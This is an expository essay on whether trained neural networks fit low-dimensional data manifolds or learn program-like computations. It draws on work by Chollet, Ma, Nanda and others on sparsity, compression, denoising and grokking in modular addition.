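# Whether deep networks learn data manifolds or symbolic knowledge, and what sparse weights show

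## What a trained network contains, and what manifold, symbol and sparse mean

Deep learning builds software by adjusting a large mathematical function, called a neural network, until its outputs match a set of examples. Most current systems that recognise images or write text are built this way. The procedure is simple and public, but researchers disagree about what the network has learned by the end. Some hold that it fits the smooth, low-dimensional surface on which its data lie. Others hold that it finds something like a computer program, perhaps one that works on symbols. Still others think that it computes with curved arrangements of its own internal numbers, in which case both descriptions are partly right. Trained networks also tend to hold many numbers that are close to zero or largely repeat one another, and more than one camp cites this as evidence for its view. Much of the disagreement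 depends on words that have several technical meanings.

### Weights, activations and training

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix (a grid of numbers) and usually passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without these nonlinear functions, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single matrix.

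The weights are the entries of the matrices. Training adjusts them, and they stay fixed when the network is in use. Activations are the numbers a layer outputs for a particular input, and a neuron is one position in that list of numbers. The network applies the same weights to a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog but produces different activations.

Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. In the standard form, which *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) sets out, the loss is a penalty for the gap between the network's output and the right answer, averaged over the training examples. Gradient descent works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The procedure contains no instruction to look for surfaces, programs or symbols,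 so any that a network ends up with come from the data, the loss, the design of the layers and the stepwise search.

### Manifolds, in four different spaces

COIL-20 is an image collection with 72 photographs of each of 20 objects, one for every 5 degrees of a full turn. Each picture has 128 by 128 pixels, so it is a list of 16,384 numbers, or one point in a space with 16,384 axes. But only the angle varies among the 72 pictures of one object, so *Unsupervised Functional Data Analysis via Nonlinear Dimension Reduction* (2020) treats them as points on a closed loop, where the pictures at 5 and 355 degrees are about equally far from the one at 0 degrees.

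That loop is a data manifold, a low-dimensional and possibly curved surface in input space near which the real data lie. Its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, is one. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) also rotates each picture within its frame, which raises the intrinsic dimension to two while the number of pixels stays the same. Because the loop is curved, averaging the front and back views pixel by pixel gives a point off the manifold, a double exposure that doesn't show the object from any angle.

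Even in this simple case, processing the pictures can distort the loop. *Transport based embeddings with topological guarantees* (2026) describes an experiment that first reduced such pictures to three dimensions. Two views that happened to look alike were mapped to the same place, so one loop became two.

Nobody knows the underlying variables of ordinary photographs, so their dimension has to be estimated. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the distances between each picture and its nearest neighbours. Doubling a small radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it if the data lie on a curve, and quadruples it if they lie on a surface. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates ranged from 26 to 43 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours were counted, compared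 with 150,528 pixel values per picture. The method assumes that the pictures lie near a manifold, a hypothesis Pope and colleagues call controversial. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, 2022) found that image data fit better on several disconnected manifolds of different dimensions than on a single one.

So far "manifold" has referred to the inputs, but the word is also used for structure inside the network. A representation manifold is a curve or surface that the activations trace as some property of the input varies. In language models, for example, the months form a circle (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026, *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*). Internal vectors need not form a manifold, however. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) lists tokens, the word-pieces that language models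 read, at which a statistical test rejects a manifold in models such as Mistral 7B.

Each point in the space of weights is a whole network. For example, a toy network might multiply its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. If it is trained on one example, with input 1 and answer 1, every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss, and those pairs form a curve. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) generalizes this by proving that when a network has n weights and d training examples, with n larger than d, the best solutions usually form a manifold of dimension n − d. This manifold is high-dimensional when the network has far more weights than examples.

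A manifold can also describe networks' predictions. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) recorded the outputs of about 150,000 snapshots of image classifiers of many designs during training. Each snapshot's predictions form one point in a space of 450,000 dimensions. Three dimensions accounted for 76% of their measure of how the points are spaced. This result describes only what the networks output on a set of images, since networks that reach the same outputs through quite different internal computations would have the same point. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fit one manifold to a model's activations and another to its output probabilities, then test whether the two correspond.

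### Programs, with and without symbols

A symbol is a discrete item that rules can operate on regardless of what it stands for. In algebra, for example, x + x = 2x holds for any number x. Many earlier attempts at artificial intelligence consisted of explicit logical rules over symbols. A network would have symbols in this sense if it applied the same operation to whatever filled a given role, including items that never appeared in that role during training.

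A program here need only be a solution that composes simple pieces, each of which takes only a few inputs. For example, a full lookup table needs 1,024 rows to tell whether the number of ones among ten binary digits is odd. A program can do the same job with a chain of nine pieces, each taking two digits and returning one. Each piece is a table of four rows, so the chain needs only 36 rows in all.

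That definition does not require the pieces to handle discrete items. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) traces how a small language model for Python code determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One step detects opening brackets, a later step averages that signal over the text so far, and another compares the average with a threshold. These steps form a program, but the depth of nesting exists only as the strength of an activation, and no item in the network stands for "two". The strength fades as the list gets longer, and on long nested lists the model closes too few brackets, a mistake that a program counting in whole numbers would not make.

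### Four kinds of sparsity

Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero. Gao and colleagues enforced it during training, and in their sparsest models about one weight in a thousand is non-zero. Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so claims about sparsity in ordinary networks nearly always refer to approximate sparsity, where most weights are small enough to set to zero with little effect on performance.

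Activation sparsity means that only a few activations are non-zero on any one input. A network can have it without weight sparsity. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, send each input through only some of their parts and leave most of the network unused, but nearly all their weights are non-zero.

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is thought to carry out one behaviour. Circuit sparsity means that the meaningful units have few connections among them, so it depends on what counts as a unit. Weight sparsity guarantees circuit sparsity if the units are single neurons, but if they are patterns spread over many neurons, the number of zeros in the weight matrices is little evidence either way.

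Compositional sparsity is a property of a function, not of the network that computes it. Danhofer and colleagues call a function of d variables compositionally sparse if it can be built from a number of parts that grows no faster than a polynomial in d, with each part depending on at most a small constant number of variables. Their example has five inputs, and each part takes at most three. This definition puts the program idea from the previous section in mathematical form. If every neuron in a network has only a few non-zero incoming weights, and the network is not too large, then the function it computes is compositionally sparse. But a network with no zero weights can compute such a function too, so a compositionally sparse function does not imply sparse weights.

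### Redundancy, and why zeros depend on the axes

Weights are redundant when far fewer numbers than there are weights would describe them. Having many zeros is one way to be redundant, but there are others. Three small matrices show the difference:

```
  J (all ones)      I (identity)      H (a rotation)

   1  1  1  1        1  0  0  0        ½   ½   ½   ½
   1  1  1  1        0  1  0  0        ½  -½   ½  -½
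   1  1  1  1        0  0  1  0        ½   ½  -½  -½
   1  1  1  1        0  0  0  1        ½  -½  -½   ½
```

J, the four-by-four matrix of ones, has no zeros. It adds its four inputs and copies the sum four times, so one column of four numbers and one row of four numbers describe it completely. Its rank, the number of independent directions that remain after the multiplication, is one. The identity matrix has twelve zeros and leaves its input unchanged. Its rank is four, so no narrower layer could do the same thing. Setting J's weights to zero one at a time would show that every weight matters, but it would not reveal that the matrix is almost entirely repetition.

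Neurons can also duplicate each other. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) trained networks with ten hidden neurons to imitate a network with four. The solutions contained neurons with identical incoming weights. One can merge such copies by adding up their outgoing weights, even if none of the copies' weights is zero.

The third matrix, H, shows that the number of zero weights in a network can change without changing what the network computes. A network of two layers, both equal to I, with no nonlinearity between them, returns its input unchanged, and 24 of its 32 weights are zero. Replacing both layers with H leaves no zeros, but the network still returns its input unchanged, because H is a rotation of four-dimensional space that is its own inverse. Multiplying by H can also create zeros, since HJ has a top row of 2s and twelve zeros below it. The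 rank stays the same in both cases, at four for I and H and at one for J and HJ.

Adding a ReLU between the two layers breaks the equivalence. The identity version still maps (0, 1, 0, 0) to itself. In the rotated version, the first layer gives (½, −½, ½, −½), the ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, and the second layer returns (½, ½, 0, 0). A nonlinearity that acts on each number separately therefore ties the computation to particular axes, so a zero in the adjoining matrices is meaningful there.

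Transformers, the design behind current language models, contain both sorts of place. Their layers contain neurons with nonlinearities. The residual stream runs between the layers. It is a shared list of activations that every layer reads from and adds to, and its axes are largely a matter of convention. *SliceGPT* (2024) relies on the fact that rotating the whole stream leaves the network's function unchanged if every component that reads from it or writes to it is adjusted to compensate. (An intervening step rescales the activations, but its simpler form depends only on their overall length, which a rotation preserves.) *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this invariance to about 14 decimal places, and confirms that a rotation without the compensation changes the function.

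Thrash, Chen and Kolouri (2026), in *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models*, use this freedom to turn the less important directions into coordinates that they can delete. This removes redundancy and leaves smaller, dense matrices rather than matrices with zeros in them, though their results table lists the compression levels under the heading "sparsity". Redundancy and sparsity are often confused, so it is worth checking which one a result is about.

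### Superposition and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "mentions a dog", and many researchers picture it as a direction in the space of activations. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single activation h, equal to the first minus the second. A ReLU applied to h recovers the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h recovers the second. This fails only when both features are 1, because h is then 0, just as it is when both are 0. If each feature is independently 1 with probability p, the ReLU readout captures a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. A purely linear readout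 captures at most half. Three features fit into two dimensions in the same way, with their directions 120 degrees apart, and recovery is perfect whenever only one is active.

Superposition relies on features being rare, and it is easy to confuse with a rotation. If two perpendicular features are rotated by 45 degrees, each of two neurons responds to both, but the directions are still perpendicular and rotating back recovers everything. Under superposition the directions overlap, so no rotation can separate them. Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as the idea that a dense network approximates a much larger, untangled sparse one. If that is right, a lack of zeros in the weights is poor evidence that the underlying computation is dense. However, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect only in very small networks and called it "very unclear" what generalises to real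 ones.

Researchers use ablation to find out which units a behaviour depends on. They replace a unit's activation with zero or with its average and see what changes. The two replacements can give different results. A neuron that always outputs 5 carries no information about the input, so setting it to its average changes nothing, but setting it to zero may disrupt every later layer. Pruning removes weights or units entirely, to see what the network can still do without them.

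Gao and colleagues found that performance on the task held up when they froze everything outside the circuit at its average, but fell severely when they ablated the circuit's few units. This is good evidence that the circuit performs the task, but it doesn't prove that the circuit is faithful, meaning that it matches what the whole network actually computes, because two mechanisms can get the same score through different steps. They themselves call this kind of ablation an imperfect measure of faithfulness.

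The dispute is about what a network's weights contain after training. They could contain a fit to the surface on which the data lie, a program, symbols that rules can act on, or curved representations that perform some of the functions of each. The dispute is also about whether small and repetitive weights support any of these answers, and whether any of the answers would mean that a network does not understand.

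## The view that networks fit the manifold their data lie on

François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network library, gave the manifold view its best-known form in *The limitations of deep learning* (2017), an essay on the Keras blog. He revised the view in the third edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python* (2025). The computer scientist Yi Ma has a more mathematical version, in which learning is a kind of compression. Chollet and Ma both attribute a network's success on new inputs to low-dimensional structure in the data.

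### Chollet's argument from geometry

Chollet starts from the fact that a network represents everything as a list of numbers, and so as a point in a space. Each layer moves the points in a simple way, and together the layers produce a complicated movement. He takes this movement to be continuous because gradient descent needs a differentiable function, so inputs that start close enough together also end up close together. He compares the process to uncrumpling a ball of paper, where the crumpled sheet is the data manifold and each layer is one small movement of the fingers.

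A single layer can move points so that a straight cut separates their labels. For example, three points lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1. The outer two have one label and the middle one has another, so no single cut separates the labels. A layer with two neurons, one computing the ReLU of x and the other the ReLU of −x, sends the points to (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0). The line now has a right-angled bend, and one straight cut separates the middle point from the other two.

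This doesn't yet explain why a network should succeed on inputs it has never seen. In *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet shuffles the labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. A small network still fits the training set but learns nothing that carries over to new digits. He concludes that generalisation depends far more on the data than on the network. An MNIST picture has 784 pixels with 256 shades each, so the number of possible pictures is nearly 1,900 digits long, and hardly any of them look like handwriting. He argues that the pictures that look like handwritten digits form a continuous surface, on which a chain of intermediate shapes connects any digit to any other.

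Gradient descent gradually fits the network's curve to the examples. At some stage, before the network starts to memorise individual pictures, that curve runs close to the surface the data lie on. A new digit then falls between digits from the training set, and the network's output for it falls between its outputs for them. Chollet calls this interpolation, and it differs from averaging pixels because it follows the surface.

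By the same argument, interpolation needs examples that cover the manifold densely, and it fails away from them. Chollet calls this local generalisation and contrasts it with people's ability to work out a moon landing from physics without first trying thousands of launches. He also thinks continuous maps are poorly suited to discrete, step-by-step procedures. In *Deep Learning with Python*, he gives the example of a transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums such as 4357 + 8936. By his account, it becomes very accurate but never exact, because it estimates answers from nearby sums and doesn't learn to carry.

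That doesn't follow from continuity alone. Let s be the sum of two digits plus any carry from the previous column, which is a whole number from 0 to 19. The function ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10) is continuous, and it equals 0 for every s up to 9 and 1 for every s from 10 upwards, so two neurons can compute the carry exactly. The function has a meaningless value of ½ at s = 9.5, but a sum of digits is never 9.5. Chollet also says that a suitable network may exist and still not be learnable. That is a claim about what gradient descent finds, which only experiments can settle.

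### From a curve to a database of programs

In the 2017 essay, Chollet wrote that a model could not, for example, learn to write the code for a software product from a description of it, however much data it had. Language models now write working software from descriptions, so his prediction now looks wrong. The current form of the argument is more compatible with such abilities.

The chapter on transformers in *Deep Learning with Python* describes a trained model as "a continuous, interpolative kind of database". It stores facts and "vector programs", functions that move points in the model's internal space. Word2Vec, a 2013 model that gave each word a vector, had a simple early example. For many male nouns, adding the same fixed vector gave a point close to the female equivalent. Rewriting a poem in Shakespeare's style would be a far more complicated function of the same type. A prompt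 works as an address in this database. Asking how to sort a list "like a pirate" retrieves a fact and a style program, and replacing "pirate" with "buccaneer" leads to a nearby location.

On this account, a model with fixed weights can reuse stored programs but can't write a new one for an unfamiliar problem. In Chollet's view, systems that search or retrain while working on a problem can write new programs, and he credits them with the progress on ARC-AGI, his own puzzle benchmark.

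This version is harder to refute than the one from 2017. A database of millions of programs, and whatever lies between them, could explain almost any success. The claim that a model fails on problems with no equivalent in its training data is hard to check when that data is most of the public internet. The revision also narrows the disagreement with people who think that networks learn programs. Both sides can now agree that the weights contain programs, and disagree about whether those programs are exact and whether a network can recombine them.

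An experiment in the same textbook is hard to reconcile with the requirement of dense coverage. It pads each MNIST picture with 784 pixels of random noise and compares the result with padding of zeros. Every noise pixel varies independently, so the intrinsic dimension of the data rises by 784, and the 48,000 training pictures are far too few to cover such a space densely. Yet accuracy on held-out pictures is only about one percentage point lower with noise than with zeros. Chollet presents this as a warning about spurious correlations, but it also shows that the network mostly learned to ignore the noise. Apparently the examples need to be dense only in the directions that matter for the answer, and the network has to discard the others.

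### Ma's theory: learning as compression

Ma's theory centres on discarding information. He and his co-authors set it out in an open-source book, *Learning Deep Representations of Data Distributions*, released in August 2025. According to the *Preface to Version 2.0*, they have since renamed it *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, with the alternative title *A Mathematical Theory of Memory*. In his 2022 lecture slides, *Data Transcription & Rate Reduction*, Ma describes real data as lying on a mixture of several low-dimensional manifolds, and defines the aim of learning as finding the most compact and simple representation of them. Brown's finding that images fit several disconnected manifolds agrees better with this description than with Chollet's single connected surface.

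Compactness needs a measure. Volume won't do, because a surface has no volume in the space around it, whatever its shape. Ma's group instead counts the bits it takes to record each point to within a fixed error. Allowing some error is what makes the compression lossy. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), a group that includes Ma, built a training objective on this idea and called it maximal coding rate reduction. For k classes, the network should make ΔR as large as possible:

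```
ΔR   = R(Z) − [ (m₁/m) R(Z₁) + … + (mₖ/m) R(Zₖ) ]

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det( I + (d / (m ε²)) Z Zᵀ )
```

Z is a table of activations with one column of d numbers for each of the m examples. Z₁ keeps only the m₁ columns for the first class, and its rate R(Z₁) uses m₁ in place of m. The product ZZᵀ, where Zᵀ is the transpose of Z, measures how widely the columns spread in each direction. I is the identity matrix, and ε is the permitted error. The determinant, det, combines the spread in all directions into one number, and the logarithm converts that number into bits.

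R(Z) is therefore roughly the number of bits per example needed to record all the activations as a single cloud. The bracketed term is the average number needed when each class has its own code. The difference, ΔR, is large when the classes together take up a lot of room but each class alone is compact. The method also fixes the scale of the activations, because the network could otherwise raise ΔR just by making every activation larger.

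For example, take two classes of two points each in a plane, with ε² = 0.1. If the first class has points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the second at (0, 1) and (0, −1), R(Z) is 3.46 bits and the bracket is 2.20, so ΔR is 1.26. If both classes lie along the horizontal axis, both terms are 2.20 and ΔR is zero. The objective therefore pushes different classes into perpendicular directions.

The book also uses this idea to design networks. The chapter *Deep Representations as Unrolled Optimization* treats the layers as successive steps of an algorithm that improves an objective of this sort, and the book derives a transformer called CRATE this way. A network designed to compress can be expected to do so, but that doesn't show whether ordinary networks also compress when they are trained only to predict correct labels or the next word.

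### How denoising finds a surface

Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, show how ordinary training can locate a manifold that no one has described. During training, a program adds random noise to images and the network learns to predict the clean versions. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps.

Let x₀ be a clean image and x the same image after adding Gaussian noise with variance σ² to every coordinate. The network minimises its average squared error by returning the mean of all the clean images that could have produced x, weighted by how probable each one is. This mean, written E[x₀|x], obeys a simple formula:

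```
E[x₀|x] = x + σ² ∇log p(x)
```

Here p(x) is the probability density of noisy images, and ∇log p(x), called the score, points in the direction in which p(x) rises fastest. The formula follows from the fact that p(x) is an average of Gaussian bumps, one centred on each possible clean image. The gradient of a bump centred on x₀ is the bump itself times (x₀ − x)/σ². Averaging these gradients and dividing by p(x) gives ∇log p(x) = (E[x₀|x] − x)/σ², which rearranges to E[x₀|x] = x + σ²∇log p(x).

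Suppose the data are Gaussian and lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with variance 1 along it, and the noise has variance 0.01. Noisy points then have variance 1.01 horizontally and 0.01 vertically. In each direction, the score of a Gaussian centred on zero is minus the coordinate divided by the variance. At the point (2, 0.3), the score is therefore −2/1.01 ≈ −1.98 horizontally and −0.3/0.01 = −30 vertically. Multiplying the score by the noise variance and adding the result to the point gives about (1.98, 0).

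So a single step removes the vertical part completely and barely changes the horizontal part. The density falls off steeply away from the axis, and the network can locate the axis from that alone. On a curved surface, this holds approximately when the noise is small compared with the size of the bends. Ma's book covers linear subspaces in an earlier chapter, and *Pursuing Low-Dimensional Distributions via Denoising* moves beyond them because real data rarely have such a simple structure.

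However, the formula also implies that a perfectly trained network would end up copying its training examples. A network trains on a finite set of images, and its training loss is lowest when it computes the formula for that set. Suppose the training set is just (1.9, 0) and (2.2, 0). At noise variance 0.01, the best output for (2, 0.3) is a weighted average of the two, about (1.95, 0), a new point on the axis. At noise variance 0.0001, which is more like the last steps of generation, nearly all the weight is on the closer point, so the output is (1.9, 0), a copy of a training example.

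A diffusion model that reached the minimum of its training loss would therefore only reproduce its training images. A model that makes new images has usefully missed that minimum by filling the gaps between examples with a smooth surface. The structure of the data can't fully explain this, because isolated points fit the training set even better than a surface does. The design of the network or the limits of training must favour the surface, so Chollet probably gives the networks too little credit. Ma and his co-authors have added a section to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* on when denoising leads to generalisation and when it leads to memorisation.

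### Compression in trained networks

For images, Pope and colleagues' estimates support the premise that data are low-dimensional, but we can't infer from this what a network does with the data.

Image classifiers compress heavily. In *Emergency of Low-dimensional Representations in Deep Models* (2025), a set of lecture slides, Zhihui Zhu reviews experiments on neural collapse. By the end of training, the activations for each class in the last hidden layer shrink towards a single point, and the class points spread out at equal angles, about 96 degrees apart for ten classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with only 10 numbers in that layer did as well as one with the usual 2,048. These results make the activations look very much like points on a flat, low-dimensional surface.

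The collapse also appears when researchers assign the labels at random or replace the photographs with random pixels, which leaves no common structure for the network to find. Collapse in the last layer seems to result from fitting any set of labels with a large enough network, so it isn't evidence that the network found the manifold of its data.

Zhu also describes compression in the middle layers of language models, which is harder to dismiss. The models received prompts such as "a b, b c, g h, m", where the right continuation is n. For each layer, the experimenters measured how much the activations varied between prompts with the same rule, relative to the distance between activations for different rules. This ratio falls through the earlier layers and rises again in the later ones, where the model applies the rule to the last letter of the prompt. The pattern is absent before training,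 and larger models compress more. In the middle layers, the network seems to discard the particular letters and keep the rule. This fits Ma's account, but we would also expect it if networks learned programs.

In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) attempted the same kind of measurement for whole language models. They compared complexity, which is how much information the activations carry about the input text, with expressivity, which is how much they carry about the text that follows. An ideal compression keeps only what helps to predict the continuation, so the ratio of expressivity to complexity measures how close a model comes to that ideal, with 1 as the limit.

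Computing these quantities exactly is impractical, so they approximate them. They scale each activation vector to length one and assign it softly to the nearest of a set of random directions. They then estimate information using entropy, which measures how evenly the vectors spread over those directions. Complexity is the total entropy minus the entropy among vectors with the same input token, and expressivity is calculated the same way with output tokens. They repeat this with runs of up to four tokens, on 10,000 samples of web text.

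Snapshots of OLMo2, an open model, show how expressivity and complexity changed during training. In the version with 7 billion weights, expressivity rose first. Then, at about the time the loss levelled off, complexity began to fall and the model moved towards the limit. The 32-billion-weight version behaved similarly, but the 1-billion-weight version fluctuated and moved slowly away from the limit. Across 47 open models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. Complexity alone had a correlation of −0.38, and expressivity alone had no significant relationship with performance.

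These results are substantial evidence that training compresses information, but weaker evidence that networks learn manifolds. The method measures how much information survives, not the shape it takes. Programs discard information too. For example, the chain of nine pieces that computes whether ten binary digits contain an odd number of ones reduces ten bits to one without using a smooth surface. The correlation across models also doesn't show that compression causes good performance, since the models differ in their data and training recipes. Conklin and colleagues cite earlier work on small networks that generalised without compressing. The amount of information the activations carry about which of two answers people prefer was a stronger predictor (0.76) than the compression ratio, so it matters what a model keeps as well as how much.

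In a companion essay, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that discarding detail brings inputs with similar roles close together, so that a new prompt lands near points that already have sensible outputs, and the model interpolates. This geometric account is close to Chollet's and seems plausible, but the paper's measurements don't test it.

### Whether text lies on a manifold

Chollet extends the manifold hypothesis from images to natural language, where it is less obvious because words can't vary gradually the way a photograph's brightness can. The blog post *How do LLMs work?* (2025) illustrates this with the vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, in which "cat" is token 9246, " upset" is token 9247, and 9246.5 means nothing.

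The usual reply is that the network first replaces each token with an embedding, a vector learned in training, and computes with that vector instead of these numbers. Tokens with related meanings tend to get nearby vectors. Positions between two embeddings at least exist, and later layers can use them.

That reply gives text a continuous space, but it doesn't show that the tokens lie on a manifold. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is 50,000 separate points, and the statistical test described earlier rejects a manifold around some of them. A defender can answer that the embedding table is only the network's first step. Attention, the step in which a transformer mixes information between positions, gives the same token different activations in different sentences, and these activations could lie on smooth surfaces even if the points in the table don't. Something like this happens with the circle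 of months.

I think this answer works, but it drops part of the original explanation. Chollet argued that networks generalise because the data already form a manifold, whereas in this answer the network has to build one.

 

Neighbouring sentences can also need very different answers. According to *Deep Learning with Python*, for a few months after its release in 2022, ChatGPT answered that 10 kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The trick question in which both weigh one kilo is common on the internet, and the model gave the answer to that question instead. This is the kind of mistake we would expect from interpolation. Chollet attributes the later correct answers to fixes for individual prompts. Alternatively, later models may have learned to compare any two weights, which would be a small program.

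## The view that training finds programs

On the program view, training normally produces small programs, such as a general rule for telling which of two objects is heavier. Zach Furman argues for this view in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, an essay he published on the forum LessWrong in January 2026. He says the idea is already common among researchers at AI companies and in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies a network's weights and activations to work out how it computes its answers.

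The hypothesis is that gradient descent searches among solutions built from simple pieces and favours the simpler solutions. Every network is a composition of layers even before training, so the claim has to be about the trained weights. Furman compares the network to an FPGA, a chip with a generic grid of logic that an engineer configures into a particular circuit. The layers correspond to the grid and the weights to the configuration.

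### An ideal learner that prefers short programs

The ideal behind this view is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It gives every possible computer program a starting probability that halves with each extra bit of length. It then discards the programs that contradict the data so far and averages the predictions of the rest, weighted by their probabilities. After 010101010101, for example, "repeat 01" gets more weight than programs that list these twelve digits and then do something else, because those programs are longer. The method's total error exceeds that of any computable method by at most a constant, which depends on the complexity of the computable method. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and even the approximations take exponential time.

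Solomonoff's method compares a list of programs, whereas gradient descent adjusts one set of weights in small steps. Furman suggests that gradient descent builds programs piece by piece and often reaches the kind of solution that Solomonoff's method would favour. His best evidence comes from a small network that researchers have reverse-engineered almost completely.

### Addition modulo 113

Adding two numbers modulo 113 means dividing their sum by 113 and keeping the remainder, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 32 comes between 31 and 33.

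The network soon got every training pair right, but it did badly on the pairs it hadn't seen. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. Power and colleagues had first reported it in 2022, in two-layer transformers.

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the trained network does. First, it places each number on a circle. For a whole number k, called the frequency, neighbouring numbers are k/113 of a full turn apart. With w = 2πk/113, the number a is at the point (cos wa, sin wa). Second, the network combines the two points using the school formulas for adding angles:

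```
cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb
sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb
```

The products are the difficult part for a network. Attention can supply them, because it scales one vector that depends on the input by a number that also depends on the input. The neurons do the rest of the work. Third, the network gives every possible answer c a score:

```
cos w(a+b−c) = cos w(a+b) · cos wc + sin w(a+b) · sin wc
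```

For each c, cos wc and sin wc are fixed numbers, so they can be weights in the output matrix, and this step is a weighted sum. Moving 113 places around the circle leads back to the start, so the network needs no separate step to compute the remainder.

The score cos(2πk(a+b−c)/113) is 1 when c is the right answer and lower for every other c. But with only one frequency, some wrong answers come very close. For 32 + 41, the right answer is 73, and the scores at k = 1 and k = 40 are:

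| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 40 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 74 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.39 |
| 25 | −0.890 | 0.998 | 0.11 |
| 76 | 0.986 | 0.925 | 1.91 |

At k = 1, 74 scores almost as high as 73, so a little noise could change the result. At k = 40, their scores are far apart because each step covers more than a third of a turn, but 25 now scores almost as high as 73. Adding the two frequencies puts 73 well ahead of both 74 and 25. 76 is still close behind, and a third frequency would help separate it from 73.

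The network in the main experiment used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five are weighted equally, the correct answer, 73, scores 5, while 74 scores about −2 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 57 and 89, score about 2.6. Four other networks, with different random starting weights, used the same method with three or four frequencies each, but the frequencies differed between networks.

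Several ablations support this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss significantly. Removing everything except those frequencies cut the loss on unseen pairs by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons with values from simple trigonometric formulas. The loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change. When they kept only ten directions in the space of neuron activations, a sine and a cosine direction for each frequency, the loss halved. When they deleted only those ten, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

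This is much stronger evidence of faithfulness than a circuit that only gets the right score, because the formulas match the network at intermediate steps as well as at the end. The network also fits the definition of a program well, since most of its neurons handle a single frequency and each frequency needs only a few products and sums.

Counting zeros would miss this structure, as it did with the rotated matrices. The matrix that maps neurons to scores has a rank of only about ten, and the embedding table is sparse only after a Fourier transform, which rewrites it as a sum of waves.

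### Why the network generalised late

Nanda and colleagues found that the algorithm had formed before the sudden rise in accuracy. During training, they tracked the network's loss when it could use only its five final frequencies, and its loss on the training pairs when it could use everything except those frequencies.

For about the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it relied on the frequencies more and more, but its accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped afterwards, as the network lost its memorised answers, which had been overriding the general method.

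The training loss was already very low, so it can't explain the change. The cause seems to be weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so a weight fades towards zero unless it keeps reducing the loss. The trigonometric method needs smaller weights than memorisation does. With less weight decay the change took much longer, and with no weight decay or other regularisation (methods that discourage complicated solutions) it didn't happen.

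This supports Furman's hypothesis, because training replaced a long list of answers with a compact method. But the preference for compactness came largely from weight decay, a rule the researchers had added. Furman accepts that weight decay drove the change in this case and says it is unclear how far the explanation extends to other networks. The amount of data also mattered, because when Nanda and colleagues supplied enough training pairs, the delay disappeared and the losses on seen and unseen pairs fell together.

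### Other solutions to the same task

Networks can also learn modular addition by a method other than trigonometric addition. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and held attention constant in some of them, which removed the easiest way to multiply. Those networks still got every answer right, but they used a different method, which Zhong and colleagues named the pizza algorithm. They called trigonometric addition the clock algorithm.

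A clock face shows how the pizza algorithm works. Both 8 + 6 and 1 + 1 equal 2 modulo 12. The point halfway between 8 and 6 lies on the spoke pointing to 7, and the point halfway between 1 and 1 is 1 itself. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, so the network can average the two inputs and find the line nearest the average. This requires absolute values instead of products, and two ReLUs can compute an absolute value.

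The method has a weakness when the inputs are opposite each other. The sum of 1 and 7 is 8 and the sum of 2 and 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre of the clock, so the method can't distinguish the two sums. The scores of a network that uses this method should therefore depend on how far apart the inputs are, and Zhong and colleagues found this pattern. When they left a network with one circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on another.

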